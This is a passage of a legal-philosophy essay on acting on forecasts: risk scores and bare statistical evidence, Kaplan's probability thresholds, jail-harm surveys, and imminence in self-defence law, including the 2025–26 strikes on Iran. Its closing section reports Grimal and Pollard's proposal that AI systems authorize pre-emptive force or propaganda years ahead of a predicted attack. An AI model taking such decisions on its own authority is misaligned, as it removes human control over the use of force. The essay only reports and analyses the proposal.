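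The U.S. Supreme Court considered how far to trust expert predictions in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983). A Texas jury had convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer, and then had to decide whether he would probably commit further violence, a condition for the death penalty. Two psychiatrists who had not examined him testified for the prosecution, answering hypothetical questions that described his record and the killing. One, James Grigson, put the chance of future violence at "one hundred percent and absolute". The jury sentenced Barefoot to death.

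In Barefoot v. Estelle (1983), the American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that psychiatrists' long-term predictions of violence were wrong at least two times out of three. The majority still upheld the use of such predictions in sentencing Thomas Barefoot, whom Texas executed in 1984. It reasoned that if ordinary jurors could predict danger, psychiatrists could too, and that cross-examination and opposing experts would expose weak predictions. It also noted that nobody claimed psychiatrists were always wrong. Justice Harry Blackmun argued in dissent that jurors would give the testimony too much weight because it came from doctors.

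A formula that was right one time in three would have been just as poor a basis for an execution, but the jury could have seen from its record how often it was wrong. Grigson instead told the jury he was certain. The psychiatrists were generalizing from a description, without an error rate, though they seemed to offer the expert judgment about one man that critics of statistics want. *Barefoot* is therefore poor support for preferring expert judgment to a score, though it supports distrusting both when the penalty is death.

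### Is a software score bare statistical evidence?

Critics of scores still have to explain what would be better evidence for a forecast. Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, apply Martin Smith's test of whether we would need a special explanation if the claim turned out to be false.

Schmidt and colleagues discuss Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison in connection with a drive-by shooting. The judge relied partly on a high COMPAS score. If Loomis had never offended again, we would have needed no special explanation, because some people with high scores don't reoffend. Suppose instead that a convict's mother says he has spent years on harder and harder drugs and in worsening trouble with the law. If he suddenly stopped offending, we would look for a reason, such as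 a religious conversion or a stable relationship. Schmidt and colleagues therefore count the score as bare statistical evidence and the mother's account as individualized evidence. They would not let a severe sentence rest on the score.

There is also a practical argument about incentives. Convicts have less reason to reform if they expect a high score whatever they do than if their recent conduct counts and can earn them a lighter sentence.

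The mother's account is more like the score than it seems. Her son's decline suggests more crime only because people in decline often continue that way, and many offenders give up crime as they get older without any conversion. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that an individualized prediction isn't necessarily reliable. A judge who preferred the mother's account could be choosing the right kind of evidence but deciding more cases wrongly.

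Evidence is not bare statistics just because software produced it. In 2016 a California court convicted Martell Chubbs of a 1977 murder after a DNA database search. A program called TrueAllele calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable if the DNA was his than if it came from an unrelated Black person. Schmidt and colleagues argue that his guilt is the best explanation of the match, because if he were innocent, someone else would have to be the killer and the match would have to be an enormous coincidence. They conclude that the match gives the support that Smith's theory requires, although Smith himself thinks that DNA alone does not.

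Their argument assumes that the program's figure is right. The laboratory that first analysed the sample put the chance of a random match at 1 in 10,000. Schmidt and colleagues assume 800,000 possible suspects, so about 80 innocent men would match at that rate. If DNA were the only evidence, the chance that the sample came from Chubbs would be about 1 in 81. The maker of TrueAllele treated its code as a trade secret, which made the program's larger figure hard for the defence to test.

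A crime that hasn't happened has left no trace for a score to explain. Schmidt and colleagues still accept that software could in theory produce individualized predictions, though COMPAS does not. An AI forecaster that read the mother's statement would come closer to this, since some of its evidence would concern her son in particular. The court would still need to know how much that evidence affected the result. If the forecast stayed at 60% without the statement, it would rest on the same sort of facts as a points tool.

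## How probable is probable enough

A court that trusts a forecast, and accepts the kind of evidence behind it, still has to decide whether the probability is high enough to justify detention. Wherever it sets the threshold, it will detain some people who would have harmed nobody and release some who go on to hurt someone. Raising the threshold means fewer needless detentions but more preventable attacks. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* (2024), points out that standards of proof amount to rules about when the state may coerce people.

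### Weighing two mistakes

In 1968 the law professor John Kaplan showed how to calculate how high a probability is needed to justify acting. Let p be the probability that a person is guilty or, for a forecast, that they will cause the harm if left alone. Let A be how bad it is to act against a harmless person, and F how bad it is to fail to act against a dangerous one.

If the court acts, it makes a mistake only when the person is harmless, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × A. The expected cost of doing nothing is p × F. The court should act when doing nothing would cost more:

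p × F > (1 − p) × A

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > A / (A + F)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters.

| A wrongful act compared with a wrongful failure to act | Threshold |
|---|---|
| One-tenth as bad | 9% |
| One-eighth as bad | 11% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| Ten times as bad | 91% |
| Nineteen times as bad | 95% |

If wrongly acting and wrongly failing to act are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the usual reading of the preponderance standard in civil cases. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 18th century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, uses a ratio of nineteen to one, which gives 95%.

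People have long disagreed about the right ratio. Eugene Volokh's *n Guilty Men*, a history of such ratios, includes the commandment in Exodus not to kill the innocent, which could be read as implying an infinite ratio. That gives a threshold of 100%, so a court that applied it could convict nobody.

The rule does not depend on utilitarianism. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, "utility" here can cover anything that matters, so someone who thinks convicting the innocent is unjust as well as painful can include the injustice in A. But the rule assumes that people can put numbers on these harms and compare harms to different people.

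The ratio of errors a court actually makes depends on how strong its cases are, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, so it can differ from Blackstone's ratio. If 1,000 defendants each have a 95% probability of guilt, a court with a 91% threshold convicts them all, including about 50 innocent people, and frees no guilty ones. The one general result is that a 50% threshold gives the fewest expected mistakes in total.

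Scholars also disagree about whether the threshold should change with the charge. A wrongful murder conviction does more harm than a wrongful conviction for petty theft, which raises A. But a murderer who goes free is more dangerous than a thief, which raises F. A court therefore can't determine from the seriousness of the charge alone whether to raise or lower the threshold.

### The numbers judges give

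Lawyers have also tried to put numbers on the standards directly. Gardiner collects the ranges that scholars usually give. These draw partly on a 1981 questionnaire sent to every active, senior and retired federal judge in the United States. For each of the five standards, between 164 and 175 judges gave a percentage. The last column below shows the result of applying Kaplan's rule in reverse to the judges' averages.

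| Standard | Scholars' range | Judges' average | Implied cost of a wrongful act, if a wrongful failure to act costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 10–50% | 30% | 0.4 |
| Probable cause | 30–60% | 45% | 0.8 |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Over 50% | 55% | 1.2 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 65–75% | 75% | 3 |
| Proof beyond a reasonable doubt | 90–95% | 90% | 9 |

On these figures, a judge who approves a street stop treats stopping an innocent person as less than half as bad as failing to stop an offender. The judges did not say how bad they considered either error, and many might reject this description of their decisions.

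The judges' answers varied widely around these averages. Two judges put probable cause at 10% and one put it at 90%. The most common answer was 50%, but 78 of the 166 judges chose something lower. Twenty-one judges thought proof beyond a reasonable doubt meant 100%. Judges also put "reasonable cause" lower than "probable cause", at 41% against 45%, although the Supreme Court treats the phrases as equivalent.

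Several judges disliked the exercise. Their most common complaint was that the standards call for a judgment of quality, which a percentage misrepresents. Others said that judges don't think in percentages, or that the type of case matters more than the wording of the standard. In an earlier survey, almost all judges opposed using percentages in trials.

### How the Supreme Court avoids a number

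The U.S. Supreme Court has taken the same view of probable cause, the standard for an arrest. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), a police officer stopped a car carrying three men at about three in the morning and found $763 in the glove compartment and five bags of cocaine behind the back-seat armrest. None of the men would say who owned the money or the drugs, so the officer arrested all three. Joseph Pringle, the front-seat passenger, later confessed.

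If the cocaine belonged to exactly one of the three men, and nothing else distinguished them, the probability for each was one in three. That is close to the bottom of the scholars' range and closely resembles the statistical evidence in the prison yard puzzle. The Court didn't say whether one in three was enough. It called the standard "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages" and held unanimously that the officer could reasonably infer that any or all of the men knew about the cocaine and controlled it. That inference raises the probability for Pringle above one in three, but the Court didn't say by how much.

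*Florida v. Harris* (2013) concerned a drug-sniffing dog named Aldo. Aldo signalled at the door of Clayton Harris's truck, and the police found ingredients for methamphetamine but none of the drugs Aldo had learned to detect. Some weeks later, Aldo signalled at the same truck and the police found nothing of interest. Florida's highest court wanted prosecutors to produce a dog's field record, including its false alerts, as evidence of its hit rate before relying on a signal.

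The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement as too rigid. Probable cause requires only a "fair probability", and a dog's performance in certification or training can be enough unless the defendant undermines that evidence. The Court reasonably argued that controlled tests avoid two problems with field records. A dog may smell drugs that someone removed the day before, so a search that finds nothing is not always the dog's mistake, and nobody records the cars in which the dog misses drugs.

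But even a complete record of Aldo's searches would not have settled Harris's case, because the Court has never said what hit rate would be too low. If Aldo had been right in 30% of searches, lawyers could still have argued over whether 30% was a fair probability. This vagueness causes less trouble when the evidence is a nervous driver or a smell of marijuana, since nobody has a percentage for those. A risk-assessment tool usually has a validation study, so a judge who relies on its flag can look up the hit rate and has to decide whether it is high enough.

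### What an 11% forecast asks a court to accept

At a hit rate of 11%, detention passes Kaplan's test only if preventing one violent crime outweighs about eight needless detentions.

That calculation ignores the harm of jail to the ninth person, who would have committed the crime. It would be natural to leave this out at a criminal trial, where the guilty may deserve their punishment. Stevenson and Mayson argue that a bail court may not do so. The law forbids punishment before conviction, and it presumes every defendant innocent, so the harm of jail counts in full whoever suffers it. The comparison is then between one violent crime and all nine detentions. If D is the harm of detention and V the harm of the crime, the rule becomes:

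p > D / V

This is Kaplan's rule with F set at V − D, because detaining the right person saves the victim and still harms the detainee.

Both versions assume that the only alternative to jail is unconditional release. Suppose a curfew and a GPS monitor would prevent half of the violence and do little harm. Jail would then prevent only 5.5 more crimes per 100 people, so one crime would have to outweigh about 18 detentions for jail to be justified. The calculation also assumes that the court must decide now, when it may be able to wait and learn more.

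Whether a violent crime is worse than nine detentions depends on the crime and the length of the detentions. Stevenson and Mayson ran an online survey to find out how people compare them. Stevenson described the survey's method on UVA Law's podcast *Common Law* (S4 Ep 7).

1. Respondents listed what would be hard about being in jail, and what would be hard about being the victim of a crime, so that both were fresh in their minds.
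2. They chose between the two, for example between a month in jail and a burglary. If they preferred jail, the next question offered a longer stay, such as a year.
3. They said how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the crime.

The survey covered burglary, robbery and serious assault, and asked respondents to imagine themselves being jailed and being victims of these crimes. Stevenson and Mayson worried that people asked about a stranger in jail would assume the stranger had done something bad and care less about the suffering. They also avoided measuring the harms in money, since someone who earns $40,000 a year would pay far less to avoid a burglary than a billionaire would, even if both dread it equally.

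The median respondent thought a day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault. The results were similar across race, gender and class. Nearly a third of respondents said that they or a loved one had been in jail or prison, and about another third that they or a loved one had been a crime victim. *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, Mayson and Stevenson's article for general readers in The Appeal, reports that the medians in these groups were almost the same as the overall medians.

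The median answer in Stevenson and Mayson's survey implies that a court may jail someone for a month only if it expects to prevent at least one serious assault, ten robberies or thirty burglaries. People in the highest-risk COMPAS group each have a 2.5% chance of being arrested for a violent crime within a month, so jailing them for that month would do 40 times as much harm as it prevented. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to detain, and that detention on grounds of danger should be rare. American jails hold nearly half a million people awaiting trial on any given day, though many are there because they cannot pay bail.

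### How far the survey can carry the conclusion

Respondents disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. *Visualizing Relative Harm and Detention* (Carter 2021) reproduces the spread of their answers. The last column below shows a calculated threshold, which is how likely a serious assault within a month would have to be to justify a month in jail, if the harm of jail grows in proportion to its length.

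| Respondent | Jail time as bad as a burglary | As a robbery | As a serious assault | Chance of assault needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 day | No chance is high enough |
| 25th percentile | 5 hours | 6 hours | 5 days | No chance is high enough |
| Median | 1 day | 3 days | 1 month | 100% |
| 75th percentile | 1 week | 2 weeks | 6 months | 17% |
| 90th percentile | 2 months | 1 month | 3.5 years | 2.4% |

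The 2.5% group's risk is far below the threshold for at least three-quarters of respondents. It is just above the threshold for those at the 90th percentile, if every violent offence counts as a serious assault. So a minority of respondents could consistently support detaining people whom the median respondent would release. The case for detaining the defendant in the opening case is weaker, because the 11% chance covers at least six months, and six months in jail would require a 14% chance of serious assault even at the 90th percentile.

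Economists often average people's valuations instead of taking the median, but averages give contradictory results here. The average answer equates a serious assault with more than five months in jail, because a few very long answers pull it up. Inverting each answer gives the number of assaults that are as bad as a month in jail. The average of these numbers is more than four, because some people would rather suffer an assault than spend more than a day in jail. The median is one month for one assault either way, which is a good reason to prefer it.

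The survey also left out murder, rape and domestic violence. Stevenson and Mayson thought it pointless to ask how long people would stay in jail to avoid being murdered, since most would accept a lifetime. But if a murder is as bad as 40 years in jail, even a 0.2% chance of one within a month would justify a month's detention. Murder is therefore the hardest case for any claim that danger almost never justifies jail. The problem is limited in practice, because murder is so much rarer than assault that a tool would struggle to identify anyone with even that much risk. Stevenson and Mayson allow that the circumstances of a particular case, rather than a score, may show that someone is dangerous enough to detain.

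Another objection is that a person credibly accused of threatening someone has a weaker claim to concern than the person threatened. Stevenson and Mayson are drawn to this view, though they think it conflicts with the presumption of innocence, and they don't resolve the question. By the survey's median answer, detaining the 2.5% group for a month would be worthwhile only if a court counted a detainee's suffering at no more than one-fortieth of a victim's.

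The survey compares only the harm to the detainee with the harm to the victim. Crime also frightens neighbours and costs public money, and so does jail. Stevenson and Mayson expect these effects to add to both sides of the comparison and leave the main result unchanged. Jail may also cause some of the problems it is meant to prevent. *Research roundup* (Nam-Sonenstein, 2024) summarizes evidence that even one day in jail disrupts work, increases later crime and reduces court attendance.

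### Certain that the risk is 11%

American courts have weighed the same two mistakes without using numbers. In *Addington*, the Texas courts had disagreed over whether commitment to a hospital required proof beyond a reasonable doubt or only a preponderance of the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court chose the standard in between. It admitted that analyzing how jurors understand the three standards might be largely academic, but held that the choice still mattered, partly because it expresses how much society values liberty.

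*Santosky v. Kramer* (1982) comes closer to Kaplan's reasoning. New York allowed courts to end parents' rights to their children on a preponderance of the evidence. The Supreme Court reasoned that if a court wrongly refused to end those rights, the child would stay in foster care and might still be adopted later, but if it wrongly ended them, the parents would lose their child for good. The Court therefore raised the standard to clear and convincing evidence.

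The Bail Reform Act of 1984 sets the same standard for the judge's finding that no conditions of release would reasonably assure other people's safety. The Supreme Court relied on this requirement when it upheld the Act in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). It called detention without trial a "carefully limited exception" to liberty, and accepted that the government's interest in safety can outweigh a defendant's interest in freedom. The Court did not say how likely the harm must be, and did not need to, because the defendants had challenged the Act as a whole and it only had to find that some detentions under the Act would be lawful.

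The phrase "clear and convincing" can apply to a forecast in two ways.

Under one reading, the judge must be about 75% sure that the defendant will commit violence if released. No current tool can predict rare violence with anything near that confidence, so a judge could detain hardly anyone based on a score.

The other reading requires the judge to be about 75% sure that the defendant is too dangerous to release. This fits the Act better, because the judge must decide whether release conditions would keep people safe, and a defendant can be unsafe to release without being likely to attack anyone. But, as with the Texas death penalty statute, the standard of proof then covers only the judge's certainty, and how much risk is acceptable depends on the word "reasonably". A judge who is completely sure that the risk is 11% still has to decide whether 11% is too much.

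Treating certainty and risk separately can lead a court to detain the less dangerous of two people. Suppose the law allowed detention on clear and convincing evidence of at least a 10% risk. Ana has an 11% risk, based on thousands of similar cases. Ben's risk depends on a witness who claims to have heard him threaten someone. It is 40% if the witness is right and 3% if not. The judge thinks the witness is as likely to be right as wrong, so Ben's overall risk is 21.5%, nearly twice Ana's. The judge must still detain Ana and release Ben, because a 50% chance that Ben's risk is above 10% does not meet the clear and convincing standard.

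Kaplan's rule would treat Ben as more dangerous than Ana because it uses only the overall probability. The legal approach still has some merit. Ben's high figure depends on an accusation, and the state ought to prove an accusation before using it to jail someone. The judge can also investigate Ben's case further by questioning the witness. Ana's case offers no particular fact to investigate, so her detention looks harder to justify, even though the evidence about her is better.

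A usable standard would have to specify how much risk is too much, how sure the judge must be of that risk, and what period it covers, because an 11% risk over a month is far worse than 11% over a year. Stevenson and Mayson surveyed the law and found no statute or court decision that attached a numerical risk to a defined period.

### The case against fixed numbers

Laurence Tribe, who made the blue bus case famous, concluded in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) that lawyers had greatly exaggerated the usefulness of mathematics at trial, and that it conflicted too much with other values to be used generally, even if it made verdicts more accurate. He thought jurors would give too much weight to whatever came with a number and too little to a witness's manner or a possible motive. He also thought it wrong for jurors to convict while telling themselves there was a one in twenty chance the defendant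 was innocent.

Any standard short of certainty convicts some innocent people, whether or not jurors hear the figure. Tribe would answer that a trial also teaches the public what the law values, and that a jury aiming at certainty treats the defendant better than one working to an error rate. This argument is attractive for verdicts but less persuasive for bail, where the judge openly acts on a risk and may already have a score in the file. Tribe opposed detaining people to prevent crime anyway, so he could reject the whole calculation.

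Orin Kerr, a scholar of police powers, has argued on more practical grounds that putting a number on probable cause would make decisions less accurate. A judge reading a warrant application sees only the facts that the police chose to include. An experienced judge notices what is missing, but a judge looking for 40% might just add up the facts on the page. Probabilists reply that missing evidence should itself lower the probability. Kerr's concern is that the number would discourage judges from making that adjustment.

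Louis Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) also criticizes fixed numbers, though Kaplow, an economist and lawyer, has no objection to calculation. He argues that courts should set the evidence threshold wherever it best advances social welfare, and remarks that earlier scholars had said surprisingly little about why it should be at any particular level. Kaplan's rule weighs the harm from a mistake in the case before the court, while Kaplow also counts the effect on people who never reach court. A lower threshold deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones that might look suspicious. The best threshold therefore varies with the activity and need not be 50% in civil cases.

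Applied to forecasts, this argument weakens the case for detaining people on a low threshold. Detaining people for their age or old convictions deters nobody, since they can't change either. A threshold based on recent threats might deter some people, but it might also make people afraid to say things in anger.

Decision-makers who don't state a threshold still apply one. Stevenson and Mayson quote the psychologist John Monahan and the sociologist Eric Silver, who wrote that the need to choose one was "long implicit in clinical risk assessment" and that statistical tools only make it apparent. A judge who detains defendants with an 11% chance of committing a violent crime acts as if that crime were at least eight times as bad as a needless detention, whatever reasons the judge gives, and may never have considered whether that is true.

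An unstated threshold may also be inconsistent. Judges in the 1981 survey put probable cause anywhere from 10% to 90%, so if they act on those views, whether an arrest is lawful may depend on who hears the case. Stevenson pointed out on the podcast that a judge may face bad press or lose the job when a released defendant commits a serious crime, but nobody can identify the detainees who would have done no harm. Judges who want to avoid blame will tend to detain at lower and lower risks. A published threshold would at least let voters and higher courts see how low a risk is being used to justify detention.

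Someone can still reject the weighing altogether by holding that the state may never jail a competent adult for a crime they haven't committed. That person would refuse at 11% and at 90%, so they have no hidden threshold. A judge under the Bail Reform Act can't take that position, because the Act requires a decision about danger.

A legal threshold could also be too low, or have little effect. Legislators who fear crime might set it at 5%, and defendants would then find it harder to argue against detention than they do under a vague standard. For sentencing, Slobogin's *Preventive Justice* (2021) limits that danger by combining a risk score with a cap. The range of sentences would be set by what the offender deserves, and the state would have to release the offender after the minimum sentence unless a tool showed a high risk of violent crime. No forecast could extend the sentence beyond what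 the crime deserved. Bail has no such cap because the court has not yet found the defendant guilty.

Virginia's experience suggests that judges may also ignore a published threshold if they are free to. The state uses a tool to recommend alternatives to prison for some offenders. A 2016 study that Slobogin cites found that judges imprisoned 42% of the people for whom the tool recommended an alternative, and gave alternatives to 23% of those for whom it recommended prison.

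## What imminence adds to probability

Kaplan's rule compares acting with never acting, as though an authority had only one chance to decide. Often the authority can wait, and waiting may be better than either acting now or never acting, even when the probability is well above the threshold. A threat is imminent when it is so close that waiting would remove the chance to stop it. Imminence is about whether there is still time to wait, which can't be determined from the probability alone.

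### The value of waiting

Suppose a government puts the chance that a neighbouring state will attack at 60%. The attack would do 100 units of harm, and a strike that prevented it would do 40, counting everyone hurt on both sides. If the government can only strike now or never act, it should strike, because never acting would lead to 60 units of harm on average.

Now suppose the government can wait for a decisive signal, such as crews fuelling missiles, that appears only if an attack is really coming. In 40% of cases there is no signal, and the government strikes nobody. In the other 60% it strikes late, at a cost of 40, and suffers the attack anyway if the late strike fails. If a late strike works nine times in ten, the average cost of waiting is:

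0.6 × (40 + 0.1 × 100) = 30

If it works only three times in ten, perhaps because the enemy has hidden its launchers by then, the average cost is:

0.6 × (40 + 0.7 × 100) = 66

The forecast is 60% in both cases, but the government should wait in the first and strike now in the second. The last column below gives the probability above which striking now is better than waiting.

| Chance that a late strike works | Cost of waiting at a 60% forecast | Forecast needed to strike now |
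|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 | Never enough |
| 90% | 30 | 80% |
| 70% | 42 | 57% |
| 50% | 54 | 44% |
| 30% | 66 | 40% |

With C for the cost of a strike, H for the harm of the attack and q for the chance that a late strike works, the formula behind most of that column is:

p > C / (C + (1 − q) × H)

It has the same form as Kaplan's rule, with the harm expected from a failed late strike in place of the harm of failing to act. The bottom row is an exception because a late strike there would cause 40 units of harm and prevent only 30 on average. A government that had waited would do better to accept the attack, so the threshold is 40%, the same as if it could never strike later.

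The example assumes that every real attack gives a signal. If three in ten attacks came without one, the expected harm from waiting would be 39 even if a late strike worked 90% of the time, barely less than the harm from striking at once.

### Evidence, last resort and a change of mind

One benefit of waiting is that the government gets more evidence. If it strikes whenever a forecast reaches 60%, about four in ten strikes at that threshold will hit a state that was never going to attack, and nobody will know which ones. Fuelled missiles also show what this particular state is doing, whereas a long-range forecast depends heavily on how often other states in similar disputes have gone to war.

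Waiting also gives other methods a chance. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, treats imminence as a sign that force is the last resort. A state has time to try negotiation or sanctions if it expects an attack next year, but probably not if it expects one tonight. The law doesn't require a state to try every alternative first, but the state must have good reason to expect that those it hasn't tried would fail. If this were the only reason to require imminence, a government that could prove nothing else would work wouldn't need to show that the attack was close.

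The remaining reason is that the calculation treats the neighbouring state much like a storm, although its leaders may not have decided to attack, and could change their minds if they have. If talks during the wait cut the chance of attack from 60% to 40%, the expected loss from waiting would fall from 30 to 20. Duff's objection to detaining people who could still choose not to offend applies here too, whether or not talks would reduce that loss. A government that strikes before its neighbour has decided to attack makes the neighbour's people suffer for a choice that nobody has made.

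This reason can conflict with the others. A government may have good evidence that its last chance to defend itself is about to pass, while the other side has not yet decided whether to attack. Much of the legal argument about imminence concerns such cases.

### From the *Caroline* to the last window

In 1837 British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamboat that had been supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the U.S. Secretary of State, replied that self-defence could justify such an act only if the need was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". His formula covers time and alternatives but doesn't mention probability. By that standard, a government with a 90% forecast of an attack next year must still wait, although the calculation above favours striking now even if a late strike would work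 nine times in ten.

The United Nations Charter of 1945 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers still dispute whether a state may ever act first. O'Meara (2022), in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks*, distinguishes pre-emptive force, used against an imminent attack, from preventive force, used against a threat that has not taken shape and may never do so, such as a hostile state's possible future nuclear weapons. In 2002 the United States claimed a right to act pre-emptively "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of an attack, but O'Meara classes such action as prevention. Scholars almost universally rejected the claim, and hardly any state except Israel has supported it in practice.

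Some governments have since loosened the meaning of "imminent" instead. A 2016 report by the Obama administration listed several factors for deciding whether a threat is imminent, including its immediacy, the probability of an attack, the likely scale of the harm, and whether there will be a later chance to act with less damage to bystanders. These are nearly all the quantities in the worked example. Under this reading, imminence is no longer a separate test, because a large enough harm can make up for distance in time or a low probability. A 1% chance of an attack 100 times as harmful as the one in the example has an expected harm of 100, more than twice the harm of the strike.

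O'Meara calls this reading contextual imminence, doubts that it is yet accepted law, and thinks it amounts to asking whether force is necessary. Even under this reading, force would have to be the only reasonable way to stop an attack that the state had positively identified, and a state could not strike at a latent threat, however grave.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports a related reading of imminence. Most of its experts rejected a purely temporal test and thought the critical question was whether a state that failed to act now would be unable to defend itself effectively once the attack began. In the example, this depends on the chance that a late strike works.

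Whether this "last window of opportunity" test is law became urgent in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Michael Schmitt and Nicholas Tsagourias say the test is law, while Marko Milanovic and Adil Haque deny it. Kevin Jon Heller sides with Milanovic and Haque in *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025).

### Speech that is likely to cause violence

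American courts deciding speech cases also had to choose between weighing a danger and requiring it to be imminent. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders for conspiring to advocate the overthrow of the government. It asked whether the "gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justified the restriction on speech. This test was based on expected harm, so the revolution did not have to be near.

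*Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) replaced this approach. Ohio had convicted Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, over a filmed rally where he spoke of possible "revengeance" against the government. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is aimed at producing "imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. Four years later, in *Hess v. Indiana*, the Court protected a demonstrator who had talked of taking the street later, because at most this urged illegal action at some indefinite time. OpenAI's rule for reporting users to the police also paired the two conditions, calling for a "credible and imminent" threat.

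In 1927, Justice Louis Brandeis gave the main reason for requiring imminence before restricting speech, writing that if there is time for discussion, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence". Listeners may hear a reply and decide against violence, and the police can usually still stop a crowd that starts to riot. Imminence is therefore an easier rule for speech than for missiles, since a government may have no way to respond after a launch.

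### The strikes on Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a bombing campaign against Iran that killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at American targets, neighbouring countries and shipping. A ceasefire on 8 April paused the war, ThePrint reported.

U.S. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that the threat was imminent because American officials expected Israel to attack Iran and Iran to respond immediately against American forces. He said the United States was "not going to sit there and absorb a blow" and had struck first to reduce the damage. President Trump contradicted this account a few hours later.

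*Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (Just Security, 2026) criticizes Rubio's argument for depending on two uncertain predictions, that Israel would attack Iran and that Iran would then retaliate against the United States. If each were 80% likely, the chance of both would be 64%, and persuasion might have prevented either. The deeper objection is that the United States and Israel had planned Israel's first strike together for months. Washington could have used its influence to prevent the attack that it expected to provoke Iran, so force against Iran was not its last resort. The forecast may have been accurate, but it was conditional on an attack that the United States was helping to bring about.

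Rubio also said that in a year or a year and a half, Iran would cross a "line of immunity", with so many missiles and drones that nobody could act against it. Charles Dunlap, a retired U.S. Air Force general who teaches at Duke University, develops this argument in *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026). Thirteen years earlier, he had concluded that the evidence did not yet show an imminent threat from Iran's nuclear programme. But by 2026, Iran had amassed about 970 pounds of uranium enriched to 60%, days away from weapons grade, and had expelled international inspectors. It had also lost more than 70 air defence systems and radars in the June 2025 fighting and was trying to replace them from China and Russia. A later campaign would have been harder for pilots and probably worse for civilians.

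This evidence mostly concerns how well a late strike would work. It gives much less support to the claim that Iran would attack, since a country able to build a bomb may not decide to use one, and Iran denies seeking nuclear weapons. The argument also makes it easier to lawfully attack a country when its defences are weak. Any defeated state that starts to rearm would be approaching a line of immunity, and a government could use the same reasoning to justify sabotaging a rival's AI project before it became too strong to stop.

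Israel and the United States had already claimed a last window in June 2025, eight months before the new campaign. Defenders can answer that the first strikes kept the window open. But outsiders would find the claim hard to test because it depends on intelligence that governments rarely publish. Mekay (2025) interviewed Federica D'Alessandra of the International Bar Association about the June strikes for *Airstrikes on Iran*. She said that a state using force must give enough information to show that the threat is imminent. Israel had disclosed little. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor, rejected the whole inquiry, arguing that pre-emptive strikes are always illegal unless the UN Security Council authorizes them.

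The State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, made a different argument in a statement of 21 April 2026 (*Operation Epic Fury and International Law*, Jewish Virtual Library, 2026). He called the campaign "only the latest round" of an armed conflict already under way, in which the United States was defending itself and Israel. Brian Finucane notes in *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (Just Security, 2026) that this was the administration's longest legal explanation and came almost two months after the war began.

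If the conflict was already under way, the United States did not need to show that an attack was imminent. Dunlap supports this view with a long record of violence, including more than 170 attacks by Iranian-backed militias on American forces between October 2023 and early 2024. Dunlap also cites Brian Egan, an Obama-era legal adviser, who said that a state already lawfully fighting an armed group need not show imminence again before each strike. Egan's rule was about armed groups, and it applied only until hostilities ended. Some defenders of the strikes say this conflict began in 1979, which would have freed both governments from the imminence requirement for 47 years.

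More than 100 experts in international law warned in April that the American strikes violated the UN Charter, and four military-law scholars published a reply. Both texts are in Just Security's *2026 The Iran–Israel–United States Armed Conflict In Focus Syllabus Supplement* (2026). Dunlap also defends the strikes without relying on a forecast of attack, on the ground that Iran's government had killed thousands of protesters in January, but acknowledges that most commentators thought NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo, the main precedent, was unlawful.

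### Warnings that come years early

Governments want machine forecasts partly because they give early warning, but the earlier a warning comes, the less imminent the threat is. In July 2021 General Glen VanHerck, a senior American commander, told reporters that the Pentagon was using AI to predict an opponent's behaviour days ahead instead of minutes or hours.

Grimal and Pollard, in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022), would change the law to let AI systems authorize self-defence against grave threats that are not imminent. They argue that under the present rules, a state may have to wait until defence is useless. Once nuclear missiles are in the air, for example, any response other than shooting them down is closer to revenge than to defence.

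Grimal and Pollard accept that a strike made years early can't normally be a last resort, so they judge necessity as of the time of the predicted attack. If a system in 2021 predicted an attack in 2029 and had worked through every possible move, as a chess engine does, it could establish that force will be the last resort in 2029, and then act in 2021. They propose a test with three steps.

1. The system verifies the threat and finds that it would become a grave armed attack at some future date.
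2. It applies the necessity test at that date and finds that action is a last resort.
3. It checks that any target is military and that harm to civilians would not be excessive. It also considers the aftermath, including whether people could rebuild what the action destroyed.

Their main proposal is about propaganda. In their scenario, Hegemone, a nuclear power, masses troops near its old enemy Europa and probes its computer networks. They think a military strike by Europa would probably be illegal today. But Europa could spread messages that turn people against Hegemone's forces, or encourage a neighbouring state to reclaim disputed land while those forces are elsewhere. If Europa's AI foresaw that the messages would lead others to use force, their test would determine whether Europa could go ahead. They only briefly ask whether an AI should also be able to authorize direct force.

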